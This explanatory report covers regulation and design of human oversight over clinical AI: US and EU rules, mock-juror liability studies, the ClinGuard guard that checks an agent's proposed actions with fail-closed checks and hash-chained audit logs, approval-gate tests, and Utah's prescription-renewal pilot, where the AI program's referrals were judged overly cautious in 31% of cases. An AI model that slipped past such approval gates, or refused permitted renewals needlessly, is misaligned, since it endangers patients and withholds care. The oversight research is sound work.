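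A program that changes a dose by itself falls outside the exemption because it does not give a recommendation to a professional, and nobody can review the basis for the change before it happens. Automated insulin delivery systems, which FDA covers in separate guidance on closed-loop devices, are an example. FDA also treats decision support for patients or their caregivers as a device, even when a person makes the final decision, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

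The classification is less clear for software that prepares an action and waits for a clinician to approve or reject it. Several of FDA's examples involve a treatment plan or report that a professional should "review, revise and finalize", which is in effect a draft. An insulin order that stays in a queue until the doctor approves it fits that description fairly well, but one that goes to the nurse at 9 p.m. unless the doctor has rejected it fits badly, because the doctor may never have reviewed it. This is an inference from the conditions, not an FDA ruling, but it suggests that whether a product waits for approval or for an objection could affect whether it needs FDA clearance.

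Turning a well-founded warning into a hard stop might also weaken a vendor's claim to the exemption. FDA's examples of exempt software include notifications about drug interactions, allergies and duplicate tests, which inform the doctor and leave the decision to her. A block she cannot dismiss comes closer to replacing her judgment, which FDA says exempt software must not be intended to do.

The guidance does not require software to enforce a rejection. It could not do so, because FDA states that its guidance documents generally "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", and the purpose of this one is to sort software into devices and non-devices. A program could fully explain its recommendation of 28 units and still have a reject button that only closes the window. If the program then sent the order anyway, it would be acting on its own and would probably be a device. The guidance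 does not address a rejection that fails because a pharmacy's computer never received it. A device manufacturer may still decide to build a block after analyzing the risks under the international standard ISO 14971.

### What health-record systems have to log

A separate set of US rules covers the electronic record systems in which many recommendations appear. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the certification criteria for these systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but doctors and hospitals need certified systems to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026). In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to survey data in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims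 Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

A certified system must let users give electronic feedback on certain recommendations. It must also let selected staff export that feedback, with at least the recommendation, the action taken, any comment, the user, the date and the location. ONC's certification guide, *Decision support interventions* (2024), adds that users do not have to give feedback. The system can collect it immediately or later, even through a separate application.

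ONC's rule requires systems to be able to record a rejection, but doesn't guarantee that anyone records one. It also lets developers and their customers decide which actions to list. One hospital might distinguish "wrong for this patient" from "already done", while another might offer only "dismiss", so their figures couldn't be compared.

The feedback duty also excludes much of the software for which a record of rejections would be most useful. It covers "evidence-based" recommendations, such as a guideline on when to arrange a follow-up appointment, but not predictive software, which ONC defines as technology that derives relationships from training data. The duty can therefore apply to an insulin program that uses a published dosing table, but not to one that a company trained on thousands of patients' records.

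The feedback duty also applies only to software that actively presents its recommendation to the user during normal work. ONC contrasts this with decision support that starts an action without the user's knowledge, so a system that changes an order without telling the doctor is outside the duty. A hospital would still have good reason to know when its doctors objected to such changes.

Even a complete log would not show whether a rejection stopped the action, because the minimum export has no field for what happened afterwards. The export also does not have to identify the patient, so a researcher who found that a doctor rejected a dose at 6:30 p.m. might be unable to look up what the nurse gave at 9 p.m. Developers can add a patient identifier, and hospitals that want to check whether rejections take effect should ask for one.

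On December 29, 2025, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing 34 of the agency's 60 certification criteria and revising seven, including the one on decision support. The revision would have dropped that criterion's requirements for AI "model cards", which are standard descriptions of how developers built and tested a predictive program.

ONC's final rule, published on October 28, 2026, removes only 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. It keeps the feedback duty for evidence-based recommendations under a new paragraph number. It removes the model cards and the requirement that developers analyze and manage the risks of the predictive software they supply. These changes to decision support take effect on December 28, 2026.

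According to the National Law Review, ONC based its decision partly on developers' reports of little engagement from most clinical users. That is believable, since a doctor choosing a dose has little time to read about training data. But a hospital committee deciding whether to buy or switch off a program might well read it. FDA recommends that developers who want the exemption explain how they built and tested their software, while ONC will no longer require record systems to support the display of similar information. Hospitals that want this information from vendors outside FDA's reach will have to ask for it in their contracts.

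### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and its Article 14 covers human oversight. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and interpret its output correctly;
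- remain aware of automation bias;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Overriding an output in this sense is a rejection, not an alert override.

How a doctor can reject the software's output depends on how far it has got. She can disregard a dose on a screen and override a written order, but to reverse an order that has already reached the nurse's list, she needs a way to recall it.

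Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further than the US exemption for clinical decision support software because it requires the ability to refuse an output, not just the information needed to judge it. But it doesn't say what should happen if nobody responds. A program that sends 28 units of insulin at 9 p.m. unless the doctor objects could arguably comply, since she can object. The counterargument is that a doctor busy with an emergency on another floor cannot "effectively" oversee the program. That argument seems strong for insulin, but the text does not settle the question.

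The stop button has a similar limit, because it halts the AI system but not the orders it has already sent. A "safe state" could include a fallback mode like those FDA recommends for closed-loop devices.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a list. The organization using the system may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

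Suppose a camera at a stadium matches a visitor to a list of banned fans, in a country where the law allows such a system. The stadium can turn the visitor away based on the match only if two trained employees confirm it. If one of them disagrees or is absent, or the network loses a confirmation, the stadium cannot act on the match. This is the closest the Act comes to a legal hold, because the action stays blocked until it is approved. Under the general rule in Article 14, by contrast, the visitor's protection could depend on somebody noticing a mistaken match and objecting in time.

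The two-person rule governs conduct but does not itself block the action. A stadium guard who sees a match on a screen can still stop the visitor before anyone confirms it, unless the stadium hides unconfirmed matches from guards. The rule covers only actions based on the identification, so the guard could still turn the visitor away for having no ticket. It does not apply to checks that only confirm a person is who he claims to be, such as unlocking a phone with a face. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum uses, which include some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

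These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists individually, including remote biometric identification, and the later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

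Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, AI software that is a medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. EU device law requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and has no equivalent to the American exemption for recommendations a doctor can independently review. The same insulin program could therefore be exempt in the United States and high-risk in Europe. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where Article 14 would not apply to them directly. If that becomes law, the duty to let doctors override AI would depend on what the EU puts into its medical device rules.

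The two-person rule doesn't cover medical recommendations. A hospital could adopt a similar rule for a few very dangerous drugs, but requiring two people to approve every insulin change would probably delay a lot of ordinary treatment.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

A doctor who is free to reject a recommendation may still worry about being sued if she is wrong. Researchers have tested how jurors might judge such a decision by giving people invented malpractice cases.

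Medical Xpress' *Potential jurors favor artificial intelligence* (2021) describes an online experiment in which a representative sample of 2,000 US adults each read one of four scenarios. In each scenario, an AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard drug dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the doctor's decision harmed the patient. Participants then judged the doctor's liability.

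| AI recommended | Doctor's response | Dose the patient got | Judgment of the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | More favorable than if she had rejected it |
| Standard dose | Rejected | Nonstandard | Less favorable than if she had accepted it |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | Nonstandard | No clear disadvantage compared with rejecting it |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | Standard | No clear advantage from rejecting it |

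The last result is surprising because a doctor who ignores unusual advice and gives the standard dose might expect the law to protect her. Healthcare IT News reports that participants considered both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor followed the AI system.

In a simple model, a doctor gets credit *s* for giving standard treatment and credit *f* for following the software, and the two add up. When the advice is standard, accepting it earns *s* + *f* and rejecting it earns nothing. When the advice is nonstandard, accepting it earns *f* and rejecting it earns *s*, so rejecting is better by *s* − *f*. If participants saw no advantage in rejecting nonstandard advice, *f* must have been about as large as *s*, meaning that following the software counted for roughly as much as giving standard treatment. This is only a rough reading, since failing to find a difference doesn't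 prove that the two were equal.

*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarizes a randomized study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI program had also missed it than if the program had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

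Their judgments also changed when the researchers told them the program's error rate. If a program flags 100 scans for bleeding and only ten of the patients are bleeding, a radiologist who rejects a flag will usually be right. A juror who knows this may see one wrong rejection as an understandable mistake. But a juror told only that "the computer found the bleed" doesn't know how many false alarms the radiologist correctly rejected.

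A follow-up study, published in *Nature Health* on March 10, 2026, changed how the radiologist worked with the program. The researchers came from Penn State, Brown University and Seton Hall's law school, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the hypothetical case, in which a patient was scanned for a suspected stroke. The AI program flagged a bleed in the brain, but the radiologist missed it. Doctors then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury.

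Mock jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice, first without the program and then with its result (a "double read"), than when the radiologist had read it once. The injury was the same in both versions. Jurors may have taken the extra reading as evidence of care, or as a sign that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion. The finding gives hospitals a reason to record how a doctor reached a decision as well as the decision itself. It does not show that double reads catch more bleeds, and double reads take more of a radiologist's time.

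The stroke case also shows a danger in making every rejection binding. The AI flagged a bleed, which was a reason not to give the clot-dissolving drug, so treatment could go ahead once the radiologist reported no bleed. A system that enforced the radiologist's decision would have hidden the flag from the emergency team and would not have made the injury less likely. If rejecting a finding allows a dangerous treatment, it may be safer to hold the treatment until a second doctor has looked at the scan.

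All these experiments measure opinions about invented cases in which the patient has already been harmed. Medical Xpress quotes a researcher on the first study as saying that many such cases would never reach a jury, and that those that did would also depend on medical experts' testimony. Jurors never see the patients who went home well after their doctor rejected bad advice, so a doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits may accept advice more often than is good for her patients.

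### Protection for clinicians who refuse

The rules above make it easier for a clinician to refuse a recommendation, but they do not protect her from the consequences. FDA's exemption concerns a product's regulatory status, and ONC's certification rules apply to software developers. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to override a high-risk system. The Act also requires organizations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary authority, training and support, which would be hard to reconcile with punishing those overseers for every disagreement. But neither requirement gives a clinician a right to challenge her dismissal or a defense against a patient's lawsuit.

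Legal protection for clinicians who reject a software recommendation would have to come from employment law, malpractice law or a specific statute, which differ between countries and between US states. Protection from an employer and protection from a patient's claim need separate justifications. A hospital should not be able to discipline a nurse merely because she rejected more recommendations than her colleagues, since she may have sicker patients or better judgment. But a rule that shielded every rejection from malpractice claims would leave a patient without compensation when a doctor carelessly dismissed a correct warning.

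A record made at the time could help a careful doctor in either dispute. If she rejected a recommended dose of 28 units because the patient had stopped eating, and wrote that down, she has evidence that she considered the advice. An entry like "CCCC", which doctors in Riyadh gave as the reason for some overrides, would not help her in court. A hospital could also use the record against her, as some of the audience at the European Congress of Radiology feared, so it should decide in advance who may see the reasons and for what purpose.

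## AI agents that draft clinical orders and wait for approval

An AI agent in a hospital can read a patient's record, work out a new insulin dose and draft the order. A clinician who rejects the order stops the dose only if the agent has no other way to send an order to the pharmacy or the nurse. The clinician's signature, already a step in health records, can ensure this.

### Draft and signed orders

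When a doctor enters an order in an electronic record, it starts as a draft. She can still change or delete it, and nobody acts on it until she signs it. The record then marks the order as active and sends it on, for instance to the pharmacy or the laboratory. FHIR, the standard format for exchanging health data, codes these two states as "draft" and "active".

An AI agent can use the hospital's existing step for signing orders. It drafts an order, such as one for 28 units of insulin, and the doctor signs or deletes it. The hospital doesn't need to build a new queue to hold orders until they are signed.

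Requiring a signature can block an order because the pharmacy, the laboratory and the nurse's list all depend on it. The agent's account must be able to write drafts but not sign them, and the systems that act on orders must ignore drafts. The nurse's screen should not show the unsigned 28 units where she might mistake it for the current dose.

A signature doesn't prove that anyone read the order, because doctors can sign several at once. The record should mark drafts that came from an agent and show what each would change, such as a dose going from 20 units to 28 units.

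### Suggestions and system actions in CDS Hooks

CDS Hooks, a standard from Health Level Seven (HL7), lets a record system request advice from an outside program at set moments, called hooks. The "order-sign" hook fires when a clinician is about to sign an order, so it is one of the last points at which the program can return advice on the draft.

Suppose a doctor is about to sign an order for 20 units. The record system sends the draft to a dosing program, which returns a "card" recommending 28. The card can include a suggestion, a set of ready-made changes that the doctor can select. Here it would delete the 20-unit draft and create one for 28. If she selects it, the record system makes both changes. Otherwise, her draft stays as she wrote it, because the program cannot change the order without her.

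The program can also return "system actions", which the record system may apply without showing them on a card or waiting for anyone to select them. They are useful for clerical additions, such as insurance information. But if a system action changed 20 units to 28 just before the doctor signed, she would have no proposal to reject and might sign a dose she never chose. The record system controls whether system actions take effect, so a hospital can limit them to fields that don't affect treatment.

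The record system can later send the program feedback that the user "accepted" or "overrode" a card, sometimes with a reason. "Overrode" covers both a doctor who dismisses a warning about her own order and one who refuses a dose the program proposed, so a count of overridden cards can mix dismissed warnings with rejected proposals. If the doctor ignores a card, the program gets no feedback.

Feedback reports the doctor's choice to the program that gave the advice, but it does not stop the order. The record system determines whether the order goes ahead.

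### How ClinGuard checks a proposed action

Agents also do work that has no signature step, such as sending referrals. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe software from Duke University that checks an agent's proposed actions before they take effect. Their main example is finding a nursing facility for a patient who is leaving the hospital. It works as follows:

1. **Proposal.** A discharge order starts the process. ClinGuard takes a time-stamped snapshot of the relevant parts of the patient's record, and a language model proposes an action, such as sending a referral packet to a facility. The model has no permission to send the packet itself.
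2. **Fixed checks.** The proposal goes through five checks in order, stopping at the first failure. They cover the agent's permissions and the patient's privacy, the source of each claim, the hospital's and insurer's rules, the completeness of the plan, and whether a named person is responsible and has given any required sign-off.
3. **Verdict.** ClinGuard approves the proposal, returns it for revision, vetoes it or escalates it to a person.
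4. **Limited-permission execution.** If ClinGuard approves, it authorizes that exact action. A separate connector with only the permissions the action needs then carries it out. High-risk clinical orders stay drafts until an authorized clinician signs them.
5. **Audit record.** ClinGuard stores the proposal, the rules it applied, the verdict and what happened next.

ClinGuard identifies the exact action by a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the action changes. Each audit entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, so if someone later edits an entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Someone with enough access could still replace the whole log, so Wu and colleagues require the hospital to send the latest hash regularly to an outside witness.

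In a worked example of ClinGuard, the agent proposes sending a packet without a screening form that some patients need before they enter a nursing facility. The proposal fails the rule check, so the packet stays unsent while ClinGuard returns the proposal for revision and drafts a task for staff to complete the form.

ClinGuard fails closed, meaning it authorizes nothing if it cannot confirm which version of the rules applies, reach the component that authorizes actions, or write to the audit log. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that hospital work then depends on ClinGuard running, so staff need a procedure for when it is down.

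A fixed rule can still mishandle missing data. One example rule classifies a patient as unstable if average arterial pressure stays below 65 for more than 15 minutes, if the patient is receiving a vasopressor, or if the latest lactate (a blood test) is 4 or higher. The rule sends the case to a senior doctor as "unknown" only if both the pressure readings and the vasopressor data are missing. If the record shows no vasopressor but has no pressure readings, the rule as written might classify the patient as stable. The rule is only an illustration, but a hospital should test any such rule for this kind of gap before relying on it.

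### What the Duke researchers tested

Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard on past hospital records from the MIMIC-IV-FHIR research database and on computer-generated patients. They did not use it in patient care. They built the checks, the audit log and the rules for nursing-facility placement, but not the connection that would write approved actions into a commercial health record.

The test of the checks used 300 proposals and five altered copies of each, with a different fault in each copy. A fault counted as caught only if the relevant check fired on the altered copy and not on the original.

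| Fault added | Caught, 200 computer-generated cases | Caught, 100 cases from past records |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required document | 56.5% | 37% |
| Invented policy | 99% | 100% |
| Step taken too early | 100% | 100% |
| Outdated patient snapshot | 100% | 100% |
| Unfinished work reported as complete | 100% | 100% |
| All faults | 91.1% | 87.4% |

The low rates for missing documents are misleading because the original proposals already lacked a required form, so the check often fired on those too. The researchers derived the faults from ClinGuard's own rules, so the high rates show that the checks work as designed but don't measure how many real errors the checks would catch.

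In a separate speed test, ClinGuard approved none of the 674 proposals it processed, partly because the records lacked screening forms, insurance details and contact information. A system that rejects every proposal will stop all the bad ones, so blocking bad proposals doesn't show that it can approve good ones. Unaltered proposals rarely triggered most of the individual checks, but the study can't show whether ClinGuard as a whole would approve a good proposal.

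The check for human sign-off never ran, because none of these proposals listed a required sign-off. The study therefore provides no evidence about what happens after a person approves or rejects an action.

About four fifths of the escalated cases involved no violation serious enough for a hard block. If a hospital sent all of these to staff, the staff might soon dismiss them out of habit, as doctors do with drug alerts. Speed was less of a problem, since the checks typically took about a tenth of a second in a process of around 25 seconds.

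The researchers plan a trial at Duke in which hospital units switch from usual care to ClinGuard at randomly chosen times. Each unit will first run ClinGuard without letting it act, and then with human sign-off for every action that affects an outside organization. The main measures are time to placement and amount of rework. The researchers could also count rejected actions that happened anyway.

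A hospital that wants to use such a system also needs its record vendor's cooperation. According to Wu and colleagues, vendors generally let outside software read records but tightly restrict placing orders and sending referrals, often through their own platforms and separate contracts. These restrictions slow projects like ClinGuard, but they also limit what an outside agent can do by default.

### Why an approval screen may not stop the order

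A reject button can work as programmed and still have no effect on the patient. Suppose a doctor rejects a draft order for 28 units at 6:30 p.m., and the approval screen saves "rejected" in its own database. If the program that releases orders never reads that database, it can still send the order at 9 p.m. The approval log then shows a rejection, the order log shows a valid order, and neither contains an error. In Jarmak's terms, this is an advisory review rather than an effective gate.

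The program that releases the agent's orders must itself require a valid approval for each one, and it must be the only program with permission to release them.

The screen also has to show which actions are waiting for approval. One of Wu and colleagues' examples is a bundle for a patient who will probably need a nursing facility. The consultations and the referral are drafts, but the bundle is set to immediately send the patient leaflets about pneumonia and falls. That may be reasonable because the leaflets are low-risk, but a doctor who clicks "reject" on the bundle could think she had stopped everything in it. The screen should label each item "waiting for you" or "already sent".

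### Four requirements for a valid approval

An approval should cover one exact action. For the insulin order, this means the patient, drug, dose, route, time and duration that the doctor saw. A hash can enforce this, but the designer has to choose what goes into it. If the hash includes the screen layout, a cosmetic change will require a new approval, and doctors will get used to approving the same order twice. If it leaves out the injection time, someone could move the dose from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m. under the old approval.

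Any change to the action requires a new approval. In a diagram of how coding agents correct rejected work, Jarmak gives each corrected version a new identity instead of editing the version that already has a verdict. Clinical orders should work the same way. If the agent changes a dose from 28 units to 26, the new version is unapproved, even though the dose is lower. If the doctor makes the change herself, her signature on the edited order is the new approval.

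The system must check an approved order again at release. ClinGuard checks each proposal against a frozen snapshot of the record, which lets an auditor reconstruct the decision later. But a patient whose blood sugar was high at 6 p.m. may have stopped eating by 9 p.m., so the release program should compare the snapshot with the current record. It can't cancel the approval after every new entry, because a monitored patient's record changes constantly. The hospital could instead choose which changes cancel an approval. For insulin, these might be a new blood-sugar reading outside a set range, a missed meal, another insulin dose or a new kidney result.

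Both a proposal and an approval should expire. If nobody answers by 9 p.m., the proposal for 28 units expires, and a late click on "approve" must not release it. If the doctor approves at 6:30 but a fault delays the release until midnight, the approval should no longer be valid. The nurse gives the 20 units already ordered, if that dose is still safe, and the system tells the doctor that the dose was not changed.

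### An acceptance test for the insulin order

Before using an agent on real patients, a hospital can test these requirements on invented patients in a copy of its system. Testers should check the pharmacy's and nurse's lists, because the approval screen may be right even when the order is wrong. Each test below starts with an active order for 20 units and a proposal for 28.

| Test | What the testers do | Required result |
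|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approve 28 units | Exactly one order for 28 replaces the order for 20 |
| Rejection | Reject 28, then have the agent propose it again | 20 stays active; the new proposal waits and shows the earlier rejection |
| Edit | Approve 28, then change the dose to 30 | Neither dose goes out until someone approves the new version |
| Cancellation before release | Approve 28, then withdraw the approval | 20 stays active |
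| Cancellation after release | Withdraw the approval once the nurse has the order | The screen reports that the order has gone out, and the nurse gets an urgent message |
| Changed patient | Approve 28, then enter a low blood-sugar reading | 28 does not go out; the doctor gets an alert and reviews the evening dose |
| Timeout | Leave the proposal unanswered, then approve it late | 28 does not go out; the doctor learns that it lapsed |
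| Component failure | Switch off each component in turn, before and after approval | No unapproved order goes out; 20 stays active unless 28 has already replaced it; no duplicate appears after a restart |

The approval test is needed because a system that blocks every order would pass most of the other tests. ClinGuard's speed test shows that this can happen.

The restart part of the last test checks whether a crash can cause an order to be sent twice. Suppose the release program sends the order for 28 units and crashes before recording that it did so. When it restarts, it finds an approved order with no record of release and sends it again, and the patient could get 56 units. In the remedy Jarmak describes for this kind of failure, the system gives each action an identifier before carrying it out and reuses that identifier for any retry. The pharmacy's computer can then recognize the second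 message as a repeat.

A few successful tests can't rule out rare failures. If testers reject 100 proposals and none is carried out, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a system that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 tests (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 rejections without a failure. The Therac-25 error that skipped a safety check on every 256th pass would have had about a two-in-three chance of going undetected in 100 random tests. Testers should therefore also cause faults deliberately and repeat the tests after every software update.

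### Automated prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an AI program that renews prescriptions. The state made an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, on January 6, 2026, according to a letter from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026). State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signaled it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

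Doctronic's prescription refill program in Utah verifies the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and checks for drug interactions and allergies. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The initial list has 191 drugs, including psychiatric drugs and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic left out all injectable drugs, so the program does not renew injected insulin.

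Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter of April 21, describes three phases:

| Phase | When a clinician reviews a renewal | What a clinician must do if she disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| One | Before the pharmacy receives it, in every case | Withhold approval |
| Two | Soon after the program issues it | Cancel a prescription the pharmacy already has |
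| Three | Afterwards, in a random sample | Same, and only if the renewal is in the sample |

The last column is an inference from the timing of the review. In Phase One, each renewal is held until a physician approves it, so the pharmacy never receives a rejected one. From Phase Two onward, a physician's rejection has the same weakness as a CancelRx message, because the patient may collect the drug before the cancellation arrives.

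Accounts differ on how the phases work. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a Politico report that physicians must review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes Phase One as the first 250 patients and Phase Two as the next 1,000, with physicians reviewing every Phase Two decision afterwards. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in Phase Two.

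The difference between 250 patients and 250 prescriptions per class matters. If each of 250 patients renewed one prescription, physicians would review an average of about 1.3 renewals for each of the 191 drugs, and might review none for some drugs before the program began renewing them without prior approval. Good results for blood-pressure tablets are also weak evidence that the program asks the right questions before renewing an antidepressant.

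Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* reported in October 2026 that a physician still had to approve every recommended prescription renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

In Phase One, the reviewing physician can stop a renewal by withholding approval. The program must also refer complex cases and conflicting information to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can request a physician's review at any time. Healthesystems reports that pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI program. The state's letter does not specify whether a pharmacist's request holds the prescription until the physician answers, which would matter most in the later phases.

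The state can modify or cancel the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows either the office or Doctronic to end it at any time for any reason.

### What the Utah results measure

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the program did not recommend renewal, physicians agreed in 69% of cases and considered the decision overly cautious in the other 31%.

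For every 100 requests, the program would have recommended 72 renewals. Physicians would have approved about 66 of these at first review and questioned about six. A second physician would have considered about four of those six appropriate, leaving about two that neither physician supported. Of the 28 requests the program did not recommend for renewal, about nine were overly cautious referrals.

The 97% figure is biased in the program's favor because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. She could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but she had no chance to question renewals that the first had approved.

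The physicians worked for Doctronic, reviewed a small sample, and judged each renewal using the information the program had gathered. If that information didn't show that a patient's kidneys were getting worse, the physician might not have known either, and could have agreed with the program's mistake. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The office has also started an independent review of the results.

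If the disagreement rate stayed at 9% in Phase Two, physicians would question about 90 of every 1,000 renewals after pharmacies had already received them. Most of those doubts might prove unnecessary, as they did in Phase One. For the rest, safety would depend on how quickly a physician reviewed the prescription and whether the cancellation reached the pharmacy in time.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals when its decisions have been too cautious. That could spare patients unnecessary delays, but the 91% applies to the program before such a change. ClinGuard's rules for updates would be a sensible model. They require testers to rerun stored cases after a change and a named person to approve any case that only the new version would allow.

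The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. Doctronic itself used a published risk-rating framework to analyze the cases in which its program and the clinicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The lack of incidents is reassuring about the pilot, in which a physician was approving every renewal, but it is weak evidence of how safe the program would be without that approval.

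This distinction was central to a dispute with the state's medical licensing board. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the April 20 letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. State officials refused because physicians were reviewing every renewal, an argument that will no longer apply once Phase Two begins. The American College of Physicians (ACP) also argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the program is safe to use independently. It noted that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

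The draft agreement requires monthly figures on how often physicians agree with the program, along with complaints and any harm Doctronic learns of. Its reporting clause does not specifically require data on whether renewals that a physician refused still reached the pharmacy. The state could check this by comparing refusals with pharmacy records, as researchers did for cancelled prescriptions at Johns Hopkins.

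### New pilots from October 2026

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah announced on October 5, 2026. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults after checking each request against Surescripts data and screening for drug interactions and suicide risk. At first, clinicians will approve the renewals before release, but in later phases they will review them only afterwards. Nolla Health's program will go beyond renewals and prescribe certain acne drugs. Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for pelvic-floor problems, and physical therapists will review the plans in the first phase.

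Utah also signed agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, to test AI tools and report their findings, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The health systems treat patients as well as prescribe for them, so they may be able to check which drug a patient actually received after a proposal was rejected.

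## When a block should not depend on the reviewer

Blocking rejected recommendations does not stop a wrong dose that the doctor approves, such as 280 units of insulin instead of 28. A fixed limit can block that dose, but it will sometimes block one that a patient needs. Whether the limit is worth having depends on how often reviewers miss errors, how many of those errors it would catch and how much harm the mistaken blocks do.

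### How clinicians respond to wrong AI advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six invented patients and could choose whether to use suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% of participants used them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Bad advice could still mislead physicians who had taken the course. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

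Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. An AI program estimated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Where its predictions were unreliable, clinicians chose the right treatment 50% of the time after seeing them and 62% of the time without seeing them, so they were wrong in 38% of these decisions even without the software's influence.

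Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In about 7% of the AI-aided assessments, an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

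Experience usually helps reviewers when a suggestion is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the software had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). In each table cell, the first figure is the result without a wrong suggestion and the second is the result with one.

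| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly | Falsely marked brain scans rated normal |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7%, then 19.8% | 63.3%, then 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3%, then 24.8% | 60.0%, then 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3%, then 45.5% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |

The very experienced readers of the brain scans didn't change their ratings, but that result comes from only 30 readings in each condition. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar pattern for ear infections, where wrong advice misled every group except clinicians with at least 11 years' experience. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback on X-rays reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.8% among all participants.

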